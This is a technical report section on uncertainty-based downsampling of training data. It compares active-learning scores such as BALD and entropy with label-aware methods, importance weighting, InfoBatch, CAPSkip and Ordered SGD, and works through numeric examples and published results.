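Most uncertainty scores used in downsampling come from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a model chooses the samples that people should label. Active learning suits tasks where inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive. For example, *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (Ayllon, Castellanos and Ríos-Vila, 2026) uses scanned piano scores with about 2,100 symbols per page, all of which someone has to transcribe before the page can serve as a training sample.

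Kirsch (2023), in *Advancing Deep Active Learning & Data Subset Selection*, describes the usual procedure as a loop:

1. Train the model on the labelled samples.
2. Score every sample in a pool of unlabelled ones.
3. Ask an expert to label the samples with the highest scores.
4. Move those samples to the labelled set and retrain, usually from scratch.

The loop repeats until the model is accurate enough or the labelling budget runs out.

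Kirsch uses a separate term, active sampling, for choosing among samples that already have labels to train faster. Uncertainty-based downsampling is a form of active sampling. The term also covers dataset pruning, which Kirsch regards as single-step active sampling.

### What carries over and what changes

Downsampling can use active learning scores such as entropy, margin and BALD, which can be computed whether or not a sample is labelled. But a score that works well for reducing the number of labels needed may work badly for reducing computation.

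In active learning, scoring an example takes far less effort than labeling it. An elaborate score, such as one from fifty dropout passes over each page of music, is worthwhile if it saves transcribing even a few pages. In downsampling, the same fifty passes would use far more computation than they could save. Results from active learning are therefore weak evidence about downsampling. A method that reaches its target accuracy with half the labels may have used several times the computation, and a plot of accuracy against the number of labels would not show this.

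In downsampling, a skipped sample comes back in the next epoch, while in active learning it stays in the pool and contributes nothing until someone labels it. If the labeling budget runs out first, the model never learns from that sample.

A comparison by Mindermann and colleagues suggests that being able to return to skipped samples matters a lot. One of their baselines used entropy to choose a fixed subset before training. With a ResNet-18, a standard image network, it reached 55 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 87 per cent for uniform sampling. On CIFAR-100 it reached 18 per cent, against 54. The comparison does not isolate the effect of returning to skipped samples, because the fixed subset also contained fewer distinct images.

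Finally, active learning retrains the model after each choice, whereas downsampling takes one gradient step. After one step, a sample's score may have fallen only slightly, so the program can pick the same sample again in the next epoch. Scores designed for active learning also overstate the immediate benefit of that step, because they estimate what the model would learn if it fully absorbed the new label.

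Mindermann and colleagues tested how much taking single gradient steps, instead of retraining to convergence, affects the ranking of samples under their label-aware score. They compared each ranking with that of an ensemble of five networks, retrained to convergence after every batch of handwritten digits. A single network retrained in the same way had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ensemble, where 1 would mean the same order. A single network that took only one gradient step per batch had a correlation of 0.76. Single steps therefore did not seem to make the ranking worse, at least for this score and this easy dataset.

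### BALD as expected information

BALD, which the previous section introduced as a measure of disagreement between predictions, is also the amount of information that a sample's label should provide about the model's parameters. Kirsch traces this idea to 1950s work on experimental design, where each measurement was expensive and researchers wanted to choose the most informative one.

The derivation treats the model's parameters Ω as unknown. A probability distribution describes how plausible each value is given the training data, and its entropy H(Ω) measures the remaining uncertainty. If an expert labels input x as y, the distribution changes and its entropy becomes H(Ω | x, y). The information gain is H(Ω) − H(Ω | x, y).

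Before the expert answers, the label is unknown. The best available estimate is an average over the possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

expected gain = H(Ω) − Σ p(y | x) · H(Ω | x, y), summed over the labels y.

Computing this directly would mean retraining the model for every candidate and every possible label, then measuring the entropy of a distribution over millions of parameters. A symmetry avoids both. The total uncertainty about the parameters and the label together is the same whichever of the two comes first:

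H(Ω) + H(Y | x, Ω) = H(Y | x) + H(Ω | x, Y).

Here Y is the unknown label, and H(Y | x, Ω) is the average uncertainty about the label that would remain if the parameters were known. H(Ω | x, Y) is the sum in the previous formula. Rearranging gives

H(Ω) − H(Ω | x, Y) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, Ω).

The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the BALD formula from the previous section. The formula uses only predictions, so a few dropout passes are enough to estimate the gain.

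The earlier example of two ensemble members confirms that the two sides agree. One member gave the labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the other gave 0.1 and 0.9, and BALD was 0.368. If one of the members is correct and each is equally likely to be, the entropy over which one is correct is log 2, or 0.693. Whichever label arrives, the member that favoured it becomes 90 per cent likely to be correct, which leaves an entropy of 0.325. The gain is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, the same as BALD.

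BALD counts all information about the parameters equally, even if it affects predictions only on inputs the model will rarely receive. Kirsch's thesis therefore presents variants that count only information about predictions on a target set of inputs. Applying several approximations to a label-aware variant gives the score that Mindermann and colleagues use.

### Using the actual label

Active learning chooses samples before their labels are known, so it has to average over the possible labels. In training, the label is already in the dataset, so downsampling can use the information gain from that label alone, H(Ω) − H(Ω | x, y). Kirsch calls this a natural choice for active sampling. Averaging this gain over the possible labels gives BALD, just as averaging the loss over them gives entropy.

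The gain from one label can differ a lot from the average. Suppose the remaining uncertainty is between two versions of a model, A and B, and A is 80 per cent likely to be the better one. For one photograph, A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. The overall probability of "cat" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

| Label | Probability of label | Belief in A afterwards | Information gain (nats) | Surprise (nats) |
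|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.376 | 0.136 |
| dog | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.117 | 0.566 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.248 | 0.248 |

BALD gives the photograph a score of 0.248 whatever its label. If the label is "dog", the information gain is negative, because the belief in A falls from 0.80 to 0.31, which makes the choice between A and B less certain. Yet "dog" changes the beliefs more than the other label would. A selection rule based on information gain would tend to skip the photograph with this label, even though the label contradicts A, the version that seemed better.

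The last column shows an alternative that Kirsch calls surprise. It measures how far the new beliefs are from the old ones (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them) and is never negative. Surprise and information gain have the same average but rank the two labels in opposite orders, so knowing the label does not determine which score to use. Kirsch considers information gain more useful for selection. One advantage is that the gains from successive labels add up to the total gain, which is not true of surprise.

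Neither quantity is feasible to compute exactly in large networks. A common approximation replaces the distribution over parameters with a bell curve whose width depends on how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters. The score can then be independent of the label. In logistic regression, for example, each sample adds curvature in proportion to p · (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of the two labels, so the curvature is the same whichever label is correct.

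Kirsch shows that the approximate gain from the actual label then equals the approximate expected gain. The same holds for neural networks if every layer except the last is treated as fixed, a common shortcut. Using the label therefore doesn't improve a score of this kind. Kirsch also cites work by Park and colleagues (2022) in which label-free active learning methods sometimes beat many methods that use labels.

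### COPS, optimal sampling with and without labels

The label affects the gradient even when it doesn't affect the curvature. *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much the label should affect selection. Its method, COPS, draws a subset of the data once and trains a new model on it, giving each selected sample an importance weight of one over its selection probability.

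Lin and colleagues derive the selection probabilities that minimise the new model's expected loss, assuming a linear model and large samples. With two labels, 0 and 1, the probabilities are proportional to

|y − p| · d(x) if the label y is known, and

√(p · (1 − p)) · d(x) if it is not,

where p is the predicted probability of label 1. The factor d(x) is large for unusual inputs, for which the data contain few similar samples. It equals √(xᵀM⁻¹x), where M is the curvature matrix of the average loss.

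The second formula replaces the actual error in the first with the square root of its average squared value over the two possible labels. Label 1 has probability p and a squared error of (1 − p)², while label 0 has probability 1 − p and a squared error of p², so the average squared error is p · (1 − p). For equally unusual inputs, the relative selection probabilities are as follows.

| Predicted probability of label 1 | Actual label | Label known | Label unknown |
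|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | either | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With labels, COPS draws a sample that the model predicts confidently and correctly one fifth as often as one the model is undecided about. Without labels, this ratio rises to three fifths, because the model might be wrong. If the labels are correct, a downsampling rule that ignores them therefore saves less than it could.

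For a neural network, the matrix M is too large to invert, so Lin and colleagues train several networks on reserved data and measure how much the networks' outputs differ for each sample.

The theoretically optimal probabilities did badly in practice. In one test, Lin and colleagues used them to select 600 labelled photographs of planes and cars from CIFAR-10, then trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, on those photographs. It reached 63.2 per cent accuracy, while a network trained on 600 randomly chosen photographs reached 88.3 per cent. Always guessing "plane" would reach about 50 per cent.

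Lin and colleagues suspect that COPS draws too many highly uncertain samples from sparse regions of the data. The proof of optimality assumes that the model has the correct form, and departures from that form can do a lot of damage where there are few samples to correct them. A simulation with 201,000 samples, 1,000 of them of a rare type, supports this explanation. COPS did better than uniform sampling when the model had the correct form, but worse when the simulation strongly distorted the labels of the rare type.

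The remedy is to cap the uncertainty score u at a constant α and select samples with probability proportional to the capped score. With the cap, COPS beat uniform sampling on several image datasets and a film-review dataset, both with and without labels.

The importance weights still use the original score, so a sample whose score is three times the cap contributes, on average, a third as much to the training loss as a sample below the cap. Most downsampling methods use no such weights, so uncertain samples contribute more than they would under uniform sampling. The success of the capped version is not evidence that this helps.

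COPS would also be a poor way to save computation in a single training run. In the plane-and-car test, Lin and colleagues trained ten networks on 2,000 photographs in order to choose 600 photographs for one more network.

### Active-learning scores in online batch selection

In an appendix, Mindermann and colleagues tested active-learning scores in online batch selection. They used Monte Carlo dropout to obtain several predictions for each candidate and kept the candidates with the highest scores. Three of the scores don't use labels: predictive entropy, BALD and conditional entropy (the average entropy of the individual predictions). The fourth, loss minus conditional entropy, uses labels and favours samples with a high loss unless their labels seem inherently unpredictable.

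All four methods sped up training on MNIST, but none did on CIFAR-10. Mindermann and colleagues' proposed score sped up training on both. They conclude that active-learning methods may fail to speed up training when applied naively to online batch selection.

The MNIST speed-up is measured in training steps and probably doesn't save computation. BALD needs at least two forward passes per candidate, and the paper usually scores ten candidates for each one kept. Scoring therefore takes at least 20 forward passes per kept sample, while training on that sample takes as much compute as three. BALD would have to reach the target accuracy in no more than about 13 per cent of the usual number of steps to break even.

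The MNIST result is also weak evidence about which kind of uncertainty is useful. Selecting samples by conditional entropy sped up training too, even though it favours samples with ambiguous labels, which active learning is meant to avoid. This is probably because a network soon learns most MNIST digits, so any score that filters out the learnt ones will help.

The failure on CIFAR-10 has several possible causes, and the experiment cannot separate them because the dataset, the network and the dropout rate all changed together. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 512 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, while the CIFAR-10 network was a small convolutional network with a dropout rate of 0.05.

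The low dropout rate probably weakened the uncertainty estimates. At a rate of 0.05, fewer than one unit in ten switches on or off between any two passes on average, compared with half of the units at a rate of 0.5. The predictions would then be very similar, and BALD would be a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. Random variation between passes could easily be larger than that difference.

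Predictive entropy can be computed from a single prediction, so weak estimates of disagreement do not explain why it failed. If the passes barely differed, predictive and conditional entropy would also have ranked the images in almost the same order, so the CIFAR-10 test may have compared fewer distinct scores than it seems to.

The size of the network may also have mattered. A small network may lack the capacity to classify some images, so its predictions on them stay uncertain and extra updates on them achieve little. But network size is probably not the whole explanation. In the same paper, selection by loss sped up training on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with the larger ResNet-18, it took 81 epochs to reach 80 per cent accuracy, against 79 for uniform sampling, although it finished with a higher accuracy (90 per cent against 87). CIFAR-10 may contain fewer images that are safe to skip than MNIST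 does. Repeating the CIFAR-10 test with a larger network and several dropout rates would help to identify the cause.

### The most uncertain samples in music recognition

Top-k selection relies on the assumption that the most uncertain samples are the most useful. Ayllon and colleagues tested this assumption in active learning. They trained models on computer-generated sheet music, then fine-tuned them on 10 to 100 samples from collections of real scores, five of single staves (one line of music each) and two of full pages. They measured uncertainty as one minus the average probability of the model's predicted symbols.

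Ayllon and colleagues compared the most and least uncertain samples with samples near the mean, the first quartile and the third quartile of uncertainty. Both extremes did about as well as random choice, or worse. For single staves, the best samples were moderately uncertain, near the mean or the third quartile. The paper is inconsistent about full pages. Samples near the first quartile did best in the results, but Ayllon and colleagues name the third quartile in their conclusions.

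Ayllon and colleagues also ranked the samples by the model's actual error. This requires the correct transcription, which would be available in an experiment or in downsampling but not in real active learning. Choosing the samples with the highest error led to a higher error rate than choosing those with the lowest confidence, by 8.7 percentage points with a budget of 10 samples, 10.5 points with 50 and 1.6 points with 100.

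Ayllon and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is outliers, which gather at both ends of the uncertainty ranking. The evidence is limited because the study covers only one round of selection and uses one random seed for each uncertainty rule, compared with an average of ten runs for the random baseline.

An outlier probably does more harm when a model is fine-tuned on only ten samples than in ordinary downsampling, because one bad choice makes up a tenth of the data. Downsampling trains on far more samples, but it can select the same outlier in every epoch if the model's uncertainty about it stays high. If it keeps one candidate in ten, that outlier makes up ten times as large a share of the training updates as under uniform sampling. Skipping the few most uncertain candidates along with the easy ones would limit this effect with almost no extra computation.

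## What does leaving samples out do to the update?

The goal of training is to minimise the average loss over the dataset, (1/N) · Σ L_i, where N is the number of samples and L_i is the loss on sample i. Under uniform sampling, the minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of this average loss, meaning that its error averages to zero over many draws. Selecting samples by a score usually makes the estimate biased, so even the average update differs from the one that full-dataset training would make.

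### Unequal sampling changes the objective

Suppose the training program draws sample i with probability π_i and uses its gradient unchanged. The average update then follows

Σ π_i · ∇L_i, summed over all N samples.

If the selection probabilities are fixed, the expected gradient is the gradient of the weighted loss Σ π_i · L_i, where π_i is the probability of drawing sample i and L_i is its loss. A sample drawn three times as often as another therefore counts three times as much.

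The effect of uneven sampling on the final model depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose a model predicts the same number w for every input and is trained with squared error on equally many samples with targets 0 and 3. Uniform sampling leads to w = 1.5, but if samples with target 3 are drawn three times as often, the best w is 2.25. A model that can predict 0 for one group and 3 for the other can reach zero loss under either weighting, so the weights affect only how fast it does so. Large networks are closer to this second case, although two networks that fit the training data equally well can still differ on new samples.

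With uncertainty scores, the selection probabilities also change as the model learns. In *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, Liu and Li (2023) derive the objective that the updates then follow. They call it the "equivalent loss", and its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the selection probability. They study active learning for binary classification, where the program requests a label with a probability equal to the model's uncertainty. The same calculation applies when that probability is used to decide whether a sample enters the backward pass.

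For cross-entropy with the least-confidence score, and with p as the predicted probability of the correct label, the equivalent loss is

log 2 − p if p is below 0.5, and

−log p − (1 − p) otherwise.

| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy (nats) | Equivalent loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.68 |

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but the equivalent loss never exceeds 0.69. As a mistake becomes more confident and p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, cross-entropy rises by 2.3 nats and the equivalent loss by only 0.09. Correcting confident mistakes therefore does little to lower the objective. Liu and Li explain that these samples have large gradients but a small chance of selection. Selecting samples this way can also make the loss non-convex, even for logistic regression, so gradient descent may stall. With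 a fixed confidence threshold, the equivalent loss is flat beyond the threshold, so a confident mistake there has no effect on the update.

Leaving samples out doesn't change the best prediction for any single input, as long as that input's selection probability is always positive. Selection multiplies the average gradient for the input by a positive number, so the gradient's sign stays the same. But a model too limited to make the best prediction for every input has to compromise between inputs, and selection changes that compromise. With more than two labels, the reweighted gradients may not be the gradient of any loss function.

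### Importance weights

Multiplying each drawn gradient by the importance weight 1/(N · π_i) removes the bias:

Σ π_i · (1/(N · π_i)) · ∇L_i = (1/N) · Σ ∇L_i.

If the program instead decides separately for each candidate whether to keep it, each kept sample's weight is one divided by its probability of being kept. The program must then divide the weighted sum by the number of candidates, not by the number it kept.

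Any positive probabilities give the right average with these weights, but some give noisier updates than others. Katharopoulos and Fleuret calculate how much closer one step brings the parameters to the optimum, on average. The result is the progress that the full gradient would make, minus η² times the variance of the weighted gradient, where η is the learning rate. Since the average is fixed, the variance is lowest when the average squared length of the weighted gradient is lowest. That quantity is

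(1/N²) · Σ |∇L_i|² / π_i.

Because the probabilities π_i sum to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the expected squared length of the weighted gradient is at least ((1/N) · Σ |∇L_i|)². It reaches that minimum when π_i is proportional to |∇L_i|, the length of sample i's gradient, which makes every weighted gradient the same length. *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (Alain, Lamb and colleagues, 2015) describes a system built on this result, in which one group of machines searches for informative samples while another machine updates the model.

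In a simple example, a model has one parameter and is trained on four samples. Their gradients are 1, −1, 2 and 6, so the true average is 2. The program draws one sample per update.

| Sampling probabilities | Importance weights | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | not needed | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | no | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | yes | 2.0 | 2.25 |
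| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | no | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | yes | 2.0 | 19.75 |

Sampling in proportion to gradient size doubles the average update if the program leaves out the weights that correct for unequal sampling probabilities. With those weights, the average is correct and the variance is about a third of what it is under uniform sampling.

The probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 represent a case where the uncertainty score is low for a confident mistake, the sample with gradient 6. The weights correct the average here too, but they triple the variance compared with uniform sampling, because the rare sample counts as a gradient of 15 whenever the program draws it. Importance weighting therefore makes uncertainty sampling correct on average, but the updates can be noisier than with uniform sampling.

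These weights assume that each draw is independent of the others. A program that picks M different samples from N candidates, one after another, needs other weights because each pick changes the chances of the rest. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive a suitable weight for the m-th pick:

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1) · π_m) − 1 ),

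where π_m is the probability of that pick given the earlier ones. If all remaining candidates are equally likely at every pick, each weight is 1.

### Is the Recency Bias update unbiased?

Recency Bias, a method that scores samples by their recent predicted labels, draws some samples more often than others, then averages the minibatch gradients without importance weights. Yet *Carpe Diem, Seize the Samples Uncertain "At the Moment"* states in Lemma 3.3 that this update is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient.

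The four-sample example shows the lemma is false. With sampling probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the plain average of independent draws has an expected value of 4 for any minibatch size, but the true gradient is 2.

The proof contains two mistakes. The first is treating the method as equivalent to drawing a minibatch uniformly and weighting each sample by its selection probability divided by the sum of these probabilities over the minibatch. With a minibatch of one, that weight is always 1, so the replacement is just uniform sampling. The second mistake is concluding that the weighted sum must be unbiased because each gradient is unbiased under uniform sampling and the weights sum to one. This would follow if the weights were unrelated to the gradients, but the method is designed to favour particular samples. For minibatches of two different samples from the example, even the replacement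 gives an average of 2.99 instead of 2.

The paper's convergence guarantee, Theorem 3.4, relies on the lemma and so remains unproved. The measured results don't depend on the theorem. The bias shrinks during training, because the method lowers its selection pressure until sampling is uniform. Three quarters of the way through this schedule, the most uncertain samples are at most about three times as likely to be drawn as the least uncertain. A new proof might use this shrinking bias, but it would have to account for the learning rate, which falls to a hundredth of its initial value by the same point in the paper's image-classification runs.

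### Samples with no chance of selection

A sharp cut-off gives some samples a selection probability of zero, so their importance weight, which divides by that probability, is undefined. Reweighting the other samples cannot generally make up for this, because their gradients may contain no information about the missing ones. Farquhar and colleagues calculate that if a rule never selects the samples in a set I, even their corrected estimate of the average loss is too low by the total loss of the samples in I divided by N, the total number of samples.

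Top-k selection is a borderline case, since a sample competes with different candidates each time. Suppose the program keeps only the highest-scoring of four random candidates. A candidate with the median score has a (1/2)³, or 12.5 per cent, chance of being selected, while one that scores below 90 per cent of the dataset has a 0.1 per cent chance. In principle, the program could weight the lower-scoring sample by 1,000 when it is selected, but the updates would be extremely noisy. The three lowest-ranked samples in the dataset can never be selected.

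The simplest remedy is to mix in some uniform sampling. If the program draws uniformly 10 per cent of the time, each of the N samples has a probability of at least 0.1/N of being drawn, and no weight exceeds 10. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this or a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that are never zero.

### InfoBatch

*InfoBatch* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) drops low-loss samples at random and increases the weight of those that remain. It uses stored losses as the score, so the method is label-aware. Before each epoch, it keeps every sample whose stored loss is at or above the mean and drops each sample below the mean with probability r, usually 0.5. It multiplies the gradients of the low-loss samples that remain by 1/(1 − r), so a low-loss sample contributes (1 − r) · ∇L/(1 − r) = ∇L on average, the same as without selection.

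Out-of-date losses do not bias this calculation, because the weight uses the actual probability that the program would drop the sample. They only make the method less efficient, since it may drop samples whose gradients have grown. Random dropping adds a variance of |∇L|² · r/(1 − r) to each low-loss sample's contribution. At r = 0.5 this is |∇L|², which is small for samples the model has learnt.

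If 700 of 1,000 samples have losses below the mean, about 350 of them remain with weight 2, alongside 300 samples with weight 1. The total weight is still 1,000, but over 650 samples. The epoch has 35 per cent fewer updates, and each is on average 1.54 times as large. This approximates a normal epoch only if the gradient changes little from one update to the next. Qin and colleagues therefore say that the approximation works only if the learning rate is moderate and not too many samples are dropped.

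A sample dropped late in training has few epochs left in which it could be used again, so InfoBatch trains on all the data in its final phase.

Larger weights can also make training unstable. In Choi's CAPSkip experiments, InfoBatch runs temporarily collapsed at the original learning rate. Choi traced this to the last minibatch of an epoch, which could contain only a few samples, some with doubled weights. Halving the learning rate and limiting the size of the gradient prevented the collapses.

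The argument for unbiasedness would also hold with entropy in place of loss, because it depends only on the dropping probability. A confident mistake would then have a 50 per cent chance of being kept, with double weight. Its average contribution would be unchanged, but its large gradient would add much more variance than a learnt sample does.

### When uncertainty is a fair stand-in for gradient size

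Computing a separate gradient for every candidate would take more work than selection could save. Katharopoulos and Fleuret instead use the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs, which can be computed directly from the forward pass. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct label's probability. The parameter gradient also depends on the activations and on how strongly each layer affects the output. They argue that common initialisation and normalisation methods make these factors similar across samples, so the output gradient accounts for most of the differences in the parameter gradient.

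The three predictions from the report's first section show how this quantity relates to entropy and loss.

| Predicted probabilities | Correct label | Entropy | Loss | Output gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | first | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | second | 0.11 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | first | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The confident mistake has low entropy despite its large gradient. Its loss is high, but out of proportion to the gradient. The mistake has five times the loss of the uncertain sample but less than twice the output gradient, whose norm can never exceed about 1.41.

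In *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017), Katharopoulos and Fleuret proposed scoring samples by loss as a substitute for gradient norm, and reported a similar reduction in variance. A year later, they compared loss with the output gradient on CIFAR-100 by repeatedly choosing 128 of 1,024 images. Sampling by the output gradient reduced the variance almost as much as sampling by the true gradient norm, but sampling by loss increased it, especially early in training. The total squared error in the sampling probabilities was 0.002 for the output gradient and 0.017 for loss.

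For two labels, Choi's LACS paper gives the size of the output gradient as 1 − c when the model's prediction is correct and c when it is wrong, where c is the model's confidence. At a confidence of 0.99, a correct sample has a gradient of 0.01 and a wrong one has a gradient of 0.99, but a rule that ignores labels treats them alike and may drop both. Uncertainty is therefore a fair substitute for gradient size only when confident mistakes are rare.

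Confident mistakes are often rare on training data, because the model has already learnt from those labels. At the neural-network checkpoints that Choi inspected, the model had correctly classified every sample that LACS removed, and removing them changed the gradient by 0.4 to 3.6 per cent. In experiments with boosted decision trees, the model had misclassified some of the removed samples, though some of these later returned. A noisy dataset or a new batch of unfamiliar data could produce more confident mistakes than there were at these checkpoints.

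Gradient size also doesn't account for direction. If a two-label model gives each of 100 photographs a probability of 0.99 for "cat", and 99 are cats, the output gradient is −0.01 for each cat and 0.99 for the exception, so the total is zero. Dropping all 100 would leave the total output gradient unchanged, but dropping only the correct predictions would leave the exception's 0.99 with nothing to cancel it. If only 95 were cats, the total would be 4, and dropping all 100 would remove a gradient that lowers the model's confidence. The cancellation is less exact for the parameter gradients, because each photograph affects the parameters differently.

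### CAPSkip, a budget for the dropped gradient

Choi's CAPSkip accounts for such cancellation by measuring the combined gradient of the samples it plans to drop. It uses only the last layer, where each sample's exact gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the features entering the layer. The rule is label-aware and works as follows:

1. Run the forward pass and find the samples that the model classifies correctly.
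2. Sort them by the norm of their last-layer gradient, smallest first.
3. For each m, add the gradients of the first m samples, and divide the norm of the sum by the norm of the whole batch's last-layer gradient.
4. Drop the longest run of samples, starting from the smallest, for which this ratio is within a set budget. Run the backward pass on the rest.

The program still divides the kept samples' total gradient by the original batch size. The main experiments use a budget of 0.09.

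In the earlier four-sample example, the gradients 1 and −1 cancel. Dropping both and dividing the sum of the rest by four gives (2 + 6)/4 = 2, the true average. Choi constructs a two-dimensional example with three correctly classified samples, whose gradients are (0.9, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 2). The other samples' gradients sum to (0.1, 8), so the total is (0, 10). With a budget of 0.05, the sum of the dropped gradients can have a norm of up to 0.5.

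| Samples dropped | Sum of their gradients | Norm | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | yes |
| Smallest | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | no |
| Two smallest | (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 | yes |
| All three | (−0.1, 2) | 2.0 | no |

CAPSkip drops two samples in this example. A program that stopped at the first violation would drop none, and so would a rule that added up the individual norms. Dropping fewer samples isn't always safer, because returning the second sample to the backward pass would increase the dropped sum from 0.1 to 0.9.

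With a budget of 0.09, leaving samples out changes the last-layer gradient by at most 9 per cent of its norm and turns it by at most about 5 degrees. The bound doesn't cover earlier layers, where the omitted samples' gradients may not cancel. It also applies to only one step at a time, so if the missing part points in the same direction at every step, the error accumulates. After 1,000 steps, the last layer could be short by up to 90 steps of average size.

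Some evidence suggests that the bound leaves out something important. With a budget of 1, which permits very large changes, accuracy fell. Choi then restored the exact last-layer gradient after each backward pass, but this did not clearly recover the lost accuracy. The most successful correction gave each sample marked for dropping a 0.5 probability of being kept, and doubled its weight if it was. This makes the gradient unbiased in every layer, but no longer limits how far a single update can stray.

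CAPSkip also has to account for any existing sample weights. Suppose InfoBatch has doubled the weight of a sample with gradient 0.3, while another sample has gradient −0.3 and weight 1. Their unweighted gradients cancel, but dropping both samples removes 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 from the weighted update.

### When bias can help

A biased gradient does not necessarily produce a worse model. Farquhar and colleagues tested their corrective weights in active learning and found that they improved test loss in linear regression, where a few unusual points can tilt the whole line. They also tested the weights in a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on an unbalanced version of MNIST with noisy labels. There the weights removed the bias and reduced the variance of the loss estimate, but made test loss and accuracy slightly worse. In variants with balanced data, a different dataset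 or Monte Carlo dropout, results with the correction were similar to those without it or slightly worse.

Farquhar and colleagues explain this with a second kind of bias. A flexible model fits its training samples better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new samples. Active learning picks unusually hard samples, which makes the loss look too high. For the neural network on MNIST, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign. In linear regression, there was little overfitting to offset the bias from active learning.

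This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Training follows the gradient of the loss, and adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its gradient. Two errors can therefore cancel in the estimated loss without cancelling in the update. The experiments also used models trained on relatively few labelled samples. In downsampling, the model can train on skipped samples in later epochs, so it may overfit less and benefit less from the bias. Farquhar and colleagues advise correcting the bias when overfitting is unlikely or the data are highly imbalanced.

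In *Ordered SGD*, Kawaguchi and Lu (2019) introduce bias on purpose by averaging the gradients of only the b samples with the highest losses out of B. They prove that this average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a different objective, in which a sample's weight depends on the rank of its loss. With b = 1 and B = 4, the sample with the highest loss in a large dataset has about four times its ordinary weight, and the median sample has about half.

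Kawaguchi and Lu argue that this helps when small groups of samples carry information that the average loss obscures, provided those groups are not outliers or noise. In one synthetic dataset, 40 points form two small rings inside two larger rings of 960 points, and Ordered SGD fits the small rings better than ordinary training does. Their bound on the loss for new samples only partly supports the method, because one term is B/b times as large as in ordinary training when b of every B samples are kept. Keeping one sample in sixteen therefore makes that term sixteen times as large, though it shrinks as the dataset grows.

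In the experiments, the program kept all samples until training accuracy reached 80 per cent, then gradually reduced the kept fraction to one sixteenth. Average test error was lower than with ordinary training in all 18 combinations of dataset, model and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The smallest difference, 8.03 against 8.07 per cent, was well within the variation between runs.

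Some of the benefit may come from larger updates. The method averages over only the high-loss samples, so its gradients tend to be larger at the same learning rate. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, it reduced the error from 8.08 to 7.04 per cent at a fixed learning rate. When Kawaguchi and Lu tuned the learning rate for ordinary training and used the same rate for both methods, the error fell by less, from 6.94 to 6.46 per cent.

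The proof doesn't apply to selection by entropy. When two samples swap places in a ranking by loss, their losses are equal at that moment, so the weighted objective changes smoothly. Samples that swap places in a ranking by entropy may have very different losses, so the corresponding objective would jump, and the gradients of the kept samples would not include the effect of this jump.

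## What happens when uncertain samples are mislabelled, ambiguous or rare?

A sample with a high uncertainty or loss score may not be worth training on. It may be mislabelled, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "cat", or ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. It may also be so unusual that what the model learns from it applies to almost nothing else.

### How wrong and ambiguous labels affect the scores

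Suppose that someone changes 10 per cent of the labels in a ten-class dataset at random. For a clear photograph of a dog, the best possible prediction then gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and each of the other nine labels about 0.011. For a digit that is equally likely to carry the label 1 or 7, leaving the random changes aside, the best prediction is an even split. Even a perfectly trained model would have these scores:

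| Sample | Entropy (nats) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph, correct label | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Clear photograph, wrong label | 0.54 | 4.50 |
| Ambiguous digit, either label | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Selection by loss picks mislabelled samples first. Selection by entropy doesn't single them out, but it picks an ambiguous digit in every epoch because more training cannot lower the entropy of the model's prediction for it.

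This advantage of entropy may not last. A large network can eventually memorise wrong labels. As its prediction for the mislabelled dog moves from "dog" to "cat", the two are about equally likely for a while, so entropy is high. Selection by entropy would then favour the sample and could speed up the memorising.

Whether a label counts as noise also depends on the model. In the 2021 workshop version of their paper, Mindermann and colleagues suggest calling a label noisy if the chosen type of model could not predict it even with unlimited training data. By this definition, a dataset can be noisy for a small network but clean for a larger one.

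Rare inputs differ from mislabelled and ambiguous ones because their labels may be both correct and learnable. A model may be uncertain about both a corrupted image file and a scan of a rare disease, since both are unusual, but only the scan is worth training on. Mindermann and colleagues tested BALD, the disagreement score, on handwritten digits mixed with images of random pixels, which made up 20 per cent of the data. After a warm-up, about 20 per cent of the samples BALD picked were random pixels, so it neither favoured the useless images nor filtered them out.

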